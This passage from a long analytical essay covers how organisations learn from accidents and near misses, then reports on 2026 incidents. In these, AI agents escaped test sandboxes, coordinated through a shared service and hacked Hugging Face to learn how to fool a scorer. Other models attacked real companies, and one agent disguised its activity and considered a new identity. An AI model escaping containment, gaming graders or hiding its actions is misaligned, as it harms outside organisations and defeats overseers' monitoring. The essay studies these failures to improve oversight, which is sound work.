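where pᵢ is the share of causes that fall into category i, out of 23 categories such as pilot error and faulty maintenance. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four different causes scores 1.39. One executive explained why variety might help. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to put back the engines' covers, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The airline eventually realised that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because it put so much emphasis on leaving on time. Another airline that read only about the first accident would probably have learned only to remove the ice.

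The railroad study gives a more hopeful picture of laggards. Dahlin and Baum compared each railroad's accident rate with its *aspiration level*, the rate it would expect from its own past or from its peers' records. Railroads close to that level learned mostly from their own experience, while those far from it learned less from their own experience and more from other railroads'. According to a review of this research by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, railroads with worse records than their peers learned more from their peers' accidents than from their own. But even the laggards were very large companies, unlike the small specialist airlines, and could presumably afford staff to study other railroads' accidents.

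Mergers cut the number of large American freight railroads from several dozen to fewer than ten during the study period, which complicates the railroad result. A railroad's accident costs can fall because a better-run company has taken it over, which is selection by elimination rather than learning.

Banks were more likely to survive after nearby failures and near-failures than after distant ones. This could mean that bankers pay most attention to banks like their own, but it could also have little to do with learning. When a bank closes, its neighbours may gain its customers, and local regulators may start to watch the remaining banks more closely.

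People may sometimes find a colleague's failure easier to learn from than their own. A 2013 study by KC, Staats and Gino found that cardiac surgeons improved after colleagues' failed operations but learned more from their own successes than from their own failures. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that surgeons put their own failures down to bad luck and their colleagues' failures down to mistakes. This bias can work against distancing, because someone who thinks a colleague made a mistake has a reason to find out what it was. But it can also lead people to stop looking too early, as happened when people in the West blamed Chernobyl on its operators.

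### Learning that appears in random data

Researchers who interview employees usually find that organisations learn little from failure, whereas statistical studies usually find that they learn a lot. In one set of interviews, the management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They typically said 2–5%, but admitted treating 70–90% as blameworthy, which gives staff a reason to hide failures.

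Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, traced part of the disagreement to a flaw in a common statistical model:

chance of failure = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures)

Researchers conclude that organisations learn from failure if a statistical model estimates that each past failure lowers the chance of another. Bennett and Snyder tested the model on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so no learning was possible. The model still estimated that each past failure lowered the chance of another by about three percentage points, and the estimate was statistically significant.

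The error comes from how the counts grow. Between failures, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of successes climbs. Each such stretch ends with a failure, so the failure always comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch. In the fitted model, more successes therefore go with a higher chance of failure. Because the true chance never changes, more past failures must go with a lower chance to offset this. Running totals like these also drift over time, which makes the usual tests give significant results far too often.

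Bennett and Snyder then applied the model to 41,704 liver transplants, where failure meant that the patient died within a day. The model showed significant learning from past deaths, but only about half as much as when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. They recommend counting only recent failures and leaving out successes. They found that a death raised the risk for the next patient at the same hospital from about 1.1% to 1.8%. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

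This is a weak test of slow learning, because a hospital might need months to change its procedures. Bennett and Snyder don't claim that organisations never learn from failure. But when Strategy Science, which published their paper, gave it an award in 2026, the judges wrote that qualitative studies are more informative on this question than large samples without such corrections. Case histories like those of Three Mile Island and Bhopal therefore deserve more weight than a reader might expect when large statistical studies are available.

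Bennett and Snyder list both the airline study and the 2007 railroad study among those that use similar models, though they note that such studies vary in ways that may reduce the problem. For example, Haunschild and Sullivan counted only an airline's accidents from the last three years. Estimates of learning from other companies should also suffer less from the first error, because a company's own accident doesn't add to the count of other companies' accidents. But an industry's cumulative total of accidents or miles only goes up, so anything that steadily improved over the same years can look like learning from others.

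### Regulators and investigators as carriers

Companies could read about another company's accident and change their own practice, or someone else could study the accident and tell them what to do. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to American freight railroads to find out which happened. They distinguished four ways a railroad can learn: analysing its own accidents, copying what other railroads did after theirs, adopting the recommendations of outside investigators, and following new rules from a regulator that has looked for patterns across the industry.

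Railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. Recommendations and regulation statistically mediated the effect of others' accidents, meaning that one railroad's accident made another safer by leading investigators or regulators to act. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

Madsen's study of coal mines fits this account. Other mines were still safer two years after a fatal accident, and the effect grew stronger in the third and fourth years before it tapered off. BYU attributes the later improvement to stricter regulation, which takes time to write and enforce. If fear among managers were the only cause, the effect should have been strongest at the start.

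*No Firm Is an Island* studies large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011. How quickly they learned from failure depended on how active the bodies overseeing groups of airlines were and how closely those bodies monitored the airlines. Countries with strong regulators also tend to have richer airlines and newer planes, which may explain part of the difference in learning speed.

The 2025 railroad study covers the same industry and years as the 2007 study, so it does not independently confirm it. Investigators also concentrate on the worst accidents, which would have alarmed other railroads anyway. Publicity also seems to matter. Dahlin and colleagues cite research by Vinit Desai, who found that heavy press coverage of accidents led organisations to spend more on prevention, such as new railway track.

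### How lessons fade

The safety improvement at a coal mine after a fatal accident began to fade after two years and was gone after about five. Madsen told BYU that he had expected people to remember for longer. He pointed to staff turnover, which was 37% a year in the mining industry. If everyone was equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people working at the mine at the time of the accident would still be there five years later (0.63^5 ≈ 0.10). Trevor Kletz, the chemical engineer who argued for smaller stocks of dangerous chemicals, also wrote that organizations have no memory of their own because only people remember, and they move on.

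The airline study also suggests that airlines learn less from older accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan tried several ways of weighting an airline's past accidents. The weighting that fit best gave full weight to accidents from the previous year, two thirds to those from two years before, one third to those from three years before, and none to older ones.

An old accident may have less effect because the industry has changed and the lesson no longer applies, which would be harmless, or because managers have turned to other goals while the danger remains. Forgetting seems more likely in the coal mines, since the risk at a mine returned to its old level. This supports building lessons into equipment and law, as governments did after Fukushima, because a rule can stay in force after everyone who remembers the accident has left.

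Mines learned much less from minor accidents than from fatal ones. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal accident at the same mine by 7%, and only for the following year. If such effects multiplied, a mine would need 26 minor accidents in a year to lower its risk by as much as one fatal accident did (0.93^26 ≈ 0.15). Minor accidents could still be useful because they are much more common than fatal ones, but ESReDA points out that it can be harder to get an organisation interested in them.

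Kim and Miner's finding that banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from actual failures seems to contradict this. But a bank that almost collapses has been through a serious crisis, unlike a mine where someone has a minor injury. Other banks can also see how it recovered, while a failed bank shows them only what went wrong and is soon forgotten.

### When a near miss encourages risk

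People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft because of time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, a design flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the success, and much more favourably than after the loss.

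In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated rover on Mars. They learned that a severe storm was almost certain and that driving through it had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

Surviving earlier storms is some reason to suspect that the true risk is below 40%, because a rover facing a 40% risk in each storm would survive three in a row only about 22% of the time. But when asked, participants in both groups gave the risk as 40%. The near misses seem to have made participants more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it.

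Dahlin and colleagues call a good outcome from a bad process a "spurious success". NASA had many of these before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had come off the fuel tank on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* argues that recoveries from a crisis can mislead in the same way, and that a company with very little experience of recovery may be worse off than one with none.

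The way people describe a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguished *resilient* near misses, which people see as disasters that did not happen, from *vulnerable* near misses, which they see as disasters that almost happened. After a hurricane, for example, "the house came through without a scratch" suggests that the house is strong, while "a tree fell across the drive ten minutes after the family had come in" suggests that the family was lucky. In experiments about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in storm season and drilling for oil in deep water, people who read about resilient near misses took more risk. Descriptions that made the vulnerability clear removed this effect and encouraged precautions.

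These decisions were mostly about imaginary situations, but real airlines showed a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. The FAA staff who missed the near collisions around Washington's Reagan airport were making a common mistake.

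A near-miss report can thus do harm if it records only that nothing happened. It is more likely to lead to precautions if it describes what would have happened had one lucky circumstance been different. The company involved may not want to write such a report, because crediting its safeguards makes it look much better than admitting it was lucky.

### The failures that nobody sees

Selection by elimination can make learning harder because it removes the actors whose failures others could learn the most from. Jerker Denrell (2003) developed this argument in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Managers copy the successful companies around them. But failed companies have closed, so managers see too few failures, and a dangerous practice can look like a good one.

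In an invented example, fifty shipping companies load their ships safely and earn $10 million a year each. Another fifty overload theirs. Thirty of these lose ships and close, and the other twenty earn $20 million each. Someone who surveys the seventy remaining companies finds that the overloaders earn twice as much as the careful companies. If the thirty that closed count as earning nothing, the original fifty overloaders average only $8 million, less than the careful companies.

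The survey would produce the same result if forty-five of the fifty overloaders had closed, because the survivors would still earn $20 million each. The survivors' profits therefore don't show how dangerous overloading is. If new companies copy the survivors, more ships will sink, and elimination will have to remove the same recklessness again.

The problem is smaller when someone keeps a record of the failures. An accident investigator can study a crash even after the airline has closed. Near-failures also help, because the company's staff are still there to answer questions. Denrell's argument applies most strongly to small companies that close with little notice, and to risky practices that nobody connects with the closure.

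### Small accidents and surviving industries

Most of the events in these studies were not disasters. Haunschild and Sullivan combined fatal accidents with minor ones because fatal accidents were too rare to analyse separately. One of their examples is a flight attendant who was seriously injured in turbulence because she hadn't sat down. The nine largest airlines each averaged about three accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, so they had many small events to learn from. A nuclear company may never have a meltdown to learn from, and a meltdown may have different causes from the company's everyday faults.

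Statistics can't easily fill this gap. An industry that averages four disasters a decade would have two or fewer in about one decade in four by chance. Even if the industry halved its true risk, researchers would need several decades of records to be reasonably sure that it had, and by then the technology would have changed.

The industries studied also make learning look easier than it may be elsewhere. Airlines and railroads have public accident records and official investigators. Hospitals have many more failures to learn from but a worse record of learning from them. According to Dahlin and colleagues, the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half over 25 years and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while estimates of the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that rise comes from new definitions and better measurement, but they see little or no sign of improvement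 in hospitals.

To measure learning from accidents, researchers also need an industry that continues after them. When the airship Hindenburg burned in 1937, 36 people died and passenger travel by airship effectively ended. That left no other airship companies whose safety researchers could track over the next twenty years.

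## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and what other AI companies did

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was tiny compared with Bhopal or Fukushima. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and two days after OpenAI announced it, a competitor began searching its own records for similar incidents.

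### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were working as *agents*, able to use software tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how good they were at hacking. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, because these would have hidden what the models could do. Instead it relied on *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

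OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around this isolation through a shared service for installing software. They left messages for each other there and used its previously unknown flaws to reach the internet. Some then targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Most of these agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

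OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to the exercises without solving them properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

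Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes earned rewards during training after getting answers by forbidden means, which would have reinforced this behavior.

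### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents had been getting around the isolation for two months before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service; at about this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and the use of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
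| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the service and blocks the known routes |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI system |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

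The events of late May were a precursor of the break-in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the staff who answered the alert of 27 June understood that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know this or didn't see why it mattered. Unlike the warning from Davis-Besse, which failed to pass between companies, this one didn't reach another team in the same company.

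The repair in early July was too narrow because it closed only the routes that agents had already used. OpenAI did not yet understand how persistently the agents would look for new ones. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of dangerous behaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

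### Anthropic searches its records

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI, began its search on 23 July. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company found suspicious cases on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

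In the most serious incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

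Anthropic hadn't noticed either, partly because the breaches were rare, occurring in six runs, or about one in 23,500. The company usually checked only a sample of its records afterwards. If it had checked a random tenth of these runs, it would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6). Finding them all required searching every run, and OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to do so.

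Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and urged other AI companies to do similar reviews. It later ran a much larger search, using Claude to read 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. By then it counted four incidents, and it found no others as severe.

### One supplier and four AI companies

All of these breaches happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models for several developers. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also attacked a real website during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 4 August. That week Meta reported an incident that UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* called "eerily similar". On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

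These cases were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. In the Irregular tests, no model had to break out, because the test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. OpenAI therefore had two different problems that summer, one in its own sandboxes and one at a supplier.

The other companies learned the lesson indirectly. OpenAI's disaster prompted Anthropic's search, which exposed a fault at Irregular, a shared supplier, and Irregular then warned its other customers. It was acting a little like a shared safety body, but it had no duty to publish anything and waited for its customers to go public first.

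Google went the longest without public disclosure. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses it of keeping quiet for months, which is true counting from the breaches themselves. But Irregular says it told the AI companies in late July, so unless Google already knew, it waited about seven weeks. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google contacted the affected companies, but that the Wall Street Journal broke the news.

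Irregular and its customers disagree about what happened:

- **The number of incidents.** Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario.
- **The internet connection.** Irregular calls it unintentional, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. But a source told Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the connection was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had never fully agreed on the safeguards.
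- **The models' behaviour.** Irregular thinks the main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so easy to hack. Anthropic eventually concluded that its models' behaviour was part of the problem.

Anthropic's count is more credible, because Anthropic described each incident in detail while Irregular gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. He also complained that outsiders couldn't check anything in Irregular's account.

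### A test with the internet switched on

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute began a hacking test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet.

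The agents took 19 unauthorised actions involving real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to persuade one of the project's maintainers to approve it. The institute's monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute found that no harm had resulted.

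OpenAI's announcement had shown that models with reduced safeguards might attack outsiders during a test. But its models had broken out of a sealed environment, so a tester who had deliberately allowed internet access could easily have thought the lesson was about sandboxes. Anthropic's experience was more relevant. The company had stopped its hacking tests two days before the institute's began, but it did not announce this until two days after the institute had stopped its tests.

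### What the companies changed

| Organisation | Main changes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shut down the research model; paused some training; strengthened its sandboxes; required monitoring of agents' reasoning in training and tests of its stronger models |
| Anthropic | Paused hacking tests and some riskier training; added software that blocks escape attempts as they happen; wrote new rules for outside testers |
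| Google | Worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing |
| Irregular | Disabled the faulty test; expanded human review of what models do during tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Began building tighter internet controls and monitoring that can stop an agent in real time |

OpenAI's changes slowed its work. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, was still on hold in late August. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who let the test continue on 27 June would probably have had to pause it.

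In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. The company said the model had made leaps in completing tasks, so the delay was presumably costly.

Anthropic's changes are the best evidence that one company learned from another's disaster. Some dealt with faults that its own incidents had exposed. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also strengthened its sandboxes because of what had happened at OpenAI, although no Claude model had broken out of one. It moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation and made more use of its own models to look for ways out.

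Anthropic also used the details OpenAI had published to run an experiment. It trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that let it earn rewards by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outsiders. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that a Claude model could have behaved much as OpenAI's did if Anthropic had let enough flawed exercises into its training.

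The new rules for outside testers reflect both companies' experience. Testers must confirm that every exercise is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. They should also tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a false statement about the test can lead the model to treat real systems as simulated ones.

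By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its hacking tests and most of its training under the new rules. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the two companies' changes work. METR and Redwood had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

### More cases in the autumn

New cases kept appearing. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. OpenAI found that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, and the next day announced a pause in training. The research group Transluce reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website, though it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

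Several of these events happened before the summer's changes, so they don't show that the changes failed. The false tip dates from 18 July, and the attempts on the Canadian site from 28 May and 9 June. They came to light later because companies and outsiders had started looking.

But some of the disclosures were very late. In May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and one imitated an administrator's username. According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September. If other developers had heard about it in June, they could have started searching their records before the attack on Hugging Face.

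GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about what happened after the changes. OpenAI had made reducing unauthorised behaviour a priority in training, but the new model still showed too much of it. However, OpenAI caught the problem before release and delayed the launch.

### Companies that have reported nothing

There is no evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, searched its old test records or changed its practice because of these incidents. The same is true of Chinese developers and of companies that release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Meta has released such models, but its disclosure concerned a test at Irregular. The accounts of the incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular don't mention any such search.

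Some of the companies that have reported no breaches may run fewer hacking tests, or have models too weak to cause the same trouble. Others may have found breaches and kept them private, or never looked. Anthropic would not have known about its own breaches if it had not searched, so a lack of public reports is very weak evidence that a company had none.

Open-weight models will matter more as they improve, because a developer cannot add monitoring to a copy that someone else is running. OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable hacking ability soon. Platformer reported that the chipmaker Nvidia launched an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, after the incident, but the launch does not show that the group's members have changed how they test models.

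### Were these just configuration errors?

Many security experts thought the companies had been careless. Aviv Nahum, head of the security company Above Security, told Axios that the incidents were "preventable security mistakes", not an "autonomous rebellion" (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents at the four companies resulted from one badly configured test, which makes them a lesson about managing a supplier rather than about what AI can do.

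This is a good explanation of how the models in the Irregular tests reached the internet. Closing the connection would have prevented those breaches, and they were not four independent escapes. Human error also contributed a great deal to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI left its monitoring off and let a suspicious test continue. After the incident, OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when run with the instructions and software from its public products.

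But configuration doesn't explain what the models did once they were online. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, an older model, Opus 4.7, worked out in all four runs that its target was real, but this never led it to stop. A newer Claude model and Google's Gemini stopped when they recognised that they had reached real systems. The cases differed in other ways, so these were not controlled comparisons. Still, if similar faults in the test led to different behaviour, the model must matter as well as the test.

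The British test is even harder to explain as a configuration error, because the institute had given the agent internet access on purpose. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity, according to the institute's incident report, quoted by Techdirt. Internet access does not explain that response, though the institute was not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

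An AI agent breach can be blamed on the configuration or the model, much as people argued after Chernobyl about whether to blame the operators or the reactor. A company that blames only the configuration will close the internet connection and leave the model unchanged, while one that blames only the model may neglect the sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI ended up working on both the configuration and the model.

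### Was Anthropic distancing itself?

Anthropic's July announcement ended by listing four differences between its case and OpenAI's. Such a list can be a sign of distancing, so it matters whether the differences were relevant.

Anthropic found its breaches through its own search before the victims noticed, as it pointed out, but it searched only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own breach. Anthropic's earliest breach had gone unnoticed for about three months, while OpenAI detected its agents' activity about a week after they broke into Hugging Face.

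It also said that OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw to escape, while Claude had used an open connection. This is accurate and relevant to how strong a sandbox has to be, but it has little bearing on how a model behaves outside the sandbox.

The third difference was the most doubtful. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. In the same announcement, it reported that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. A month later, Anthropic revised its explanation to blame two alignment problems as well as poor security. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in documents about earlier models, so it could have mentioned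 them in July.

Finally, Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped on its own, but acknowledged that this was a single run. The model had already broken into a real company's application before it stopped.

The list was therefore partly fair analysis and partly distancing. Unlike Soviet officials after Three Mile Island, Anthropic did not use the distancing as an excuse to do nothing. It had stopped its tests a week before publishing the list, and it went on to protect itself against the kind of escape that it said had not happened to Claude.

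OpenAI also gave other companies an excuse not to learn from the incident. On the day it called the incident a warning shot for the world, it described the agents' behaviour in its technical report as arising in "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But the events it listed included impossible tasks and agents that kept working for a very long time, and any company that tests capable agents on hard problems could encounter both.

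## Reporting rules and joint oversight after the AI breaches

No American law clearly required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the most advanced AI models report serious incidents. But California officials said the attack fell below their state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance institute GovAI.

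### What the law counts as an incident

The three state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of its four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. It requires all of the following:

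- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it does so demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the first two conditions. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, though in July outsiders didn't know whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set exercises, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. The August investigation strengthened the case for deception, because it found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. The catastrophe condition is the hardest to meet, since stealing some private code is far less harmful than causing mass injury.

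A company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, but officials may not know there is anything to investigate until they receive a report. Anthropic's breaches would probably have fallen below the threshold too, because nobody was injured and its models used an internet connection that was already open.

Even when California's law applies, it requires little. The developer has 15 days to send the state the date of the incident and a short description. The law does not require an independent investigation. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $1 million, and from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary once a year. A competitor with the same fault would want more detailed information much sooner.

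The European Union's AI Act goes further by obliging providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

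Under the Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If an agent escapes from a test and staff catch it before it reaches anyone else's servers, the company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

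According to GovAI, the EU also doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely tell one another what they learn. Anthropic began searching its records because of a public disclosure that OpenAI didn't have to make.

Some of the companies already had a private way to warn each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement whose members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, can share security flaws, threats and worrying new capabilities. It was unclear how much they used it. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May 2026, and there is no sign that Anthropic learned of it through the agreement before July.

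### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some accounts call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that problems get fixed. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical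 systems in unintended ways, as several signatories' models had just done.

At least one company that had apparently not responded to the breaches alone did sign the accord. xAI had given no sign of searching its old test records, but it promised the same controls as Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

A signatory that breaks its promises faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation,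 but said it left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. The report is a reason to doubt the internal layers, because finding a problem does little good if the people an internal team reports to are in a hurry.

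### Telling the government

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model practising on a copy of a US government form had found the real form online and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. The department processed none of them. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for such reports (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

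"Immediately" could mean immediately after the event or immediately after the company finds out. When a Claude model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic didn't notice until late September. It told the police in early October, and they complained of a delay of about two months. If "immediately" means after discovery, a company that rarely checks its records could report an event months after it happened and still comply.

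In mid-October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies were NIST (the government's standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks. They defined a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not those in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, because then the main cause is the attacker.

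This definition covers the warnings of 2026 much better than the state laws do. OpenAI's agents reached the internet against the rules on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. That alone would probably have been a control incident, whereas even the break-in didn't qualify under California's law. The agencies also define a *control near miss*, an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

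Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before they resume. Companies can also report incidents and near misses to the three agencies, but no rule requires any of this.

### Auditors by the end of December

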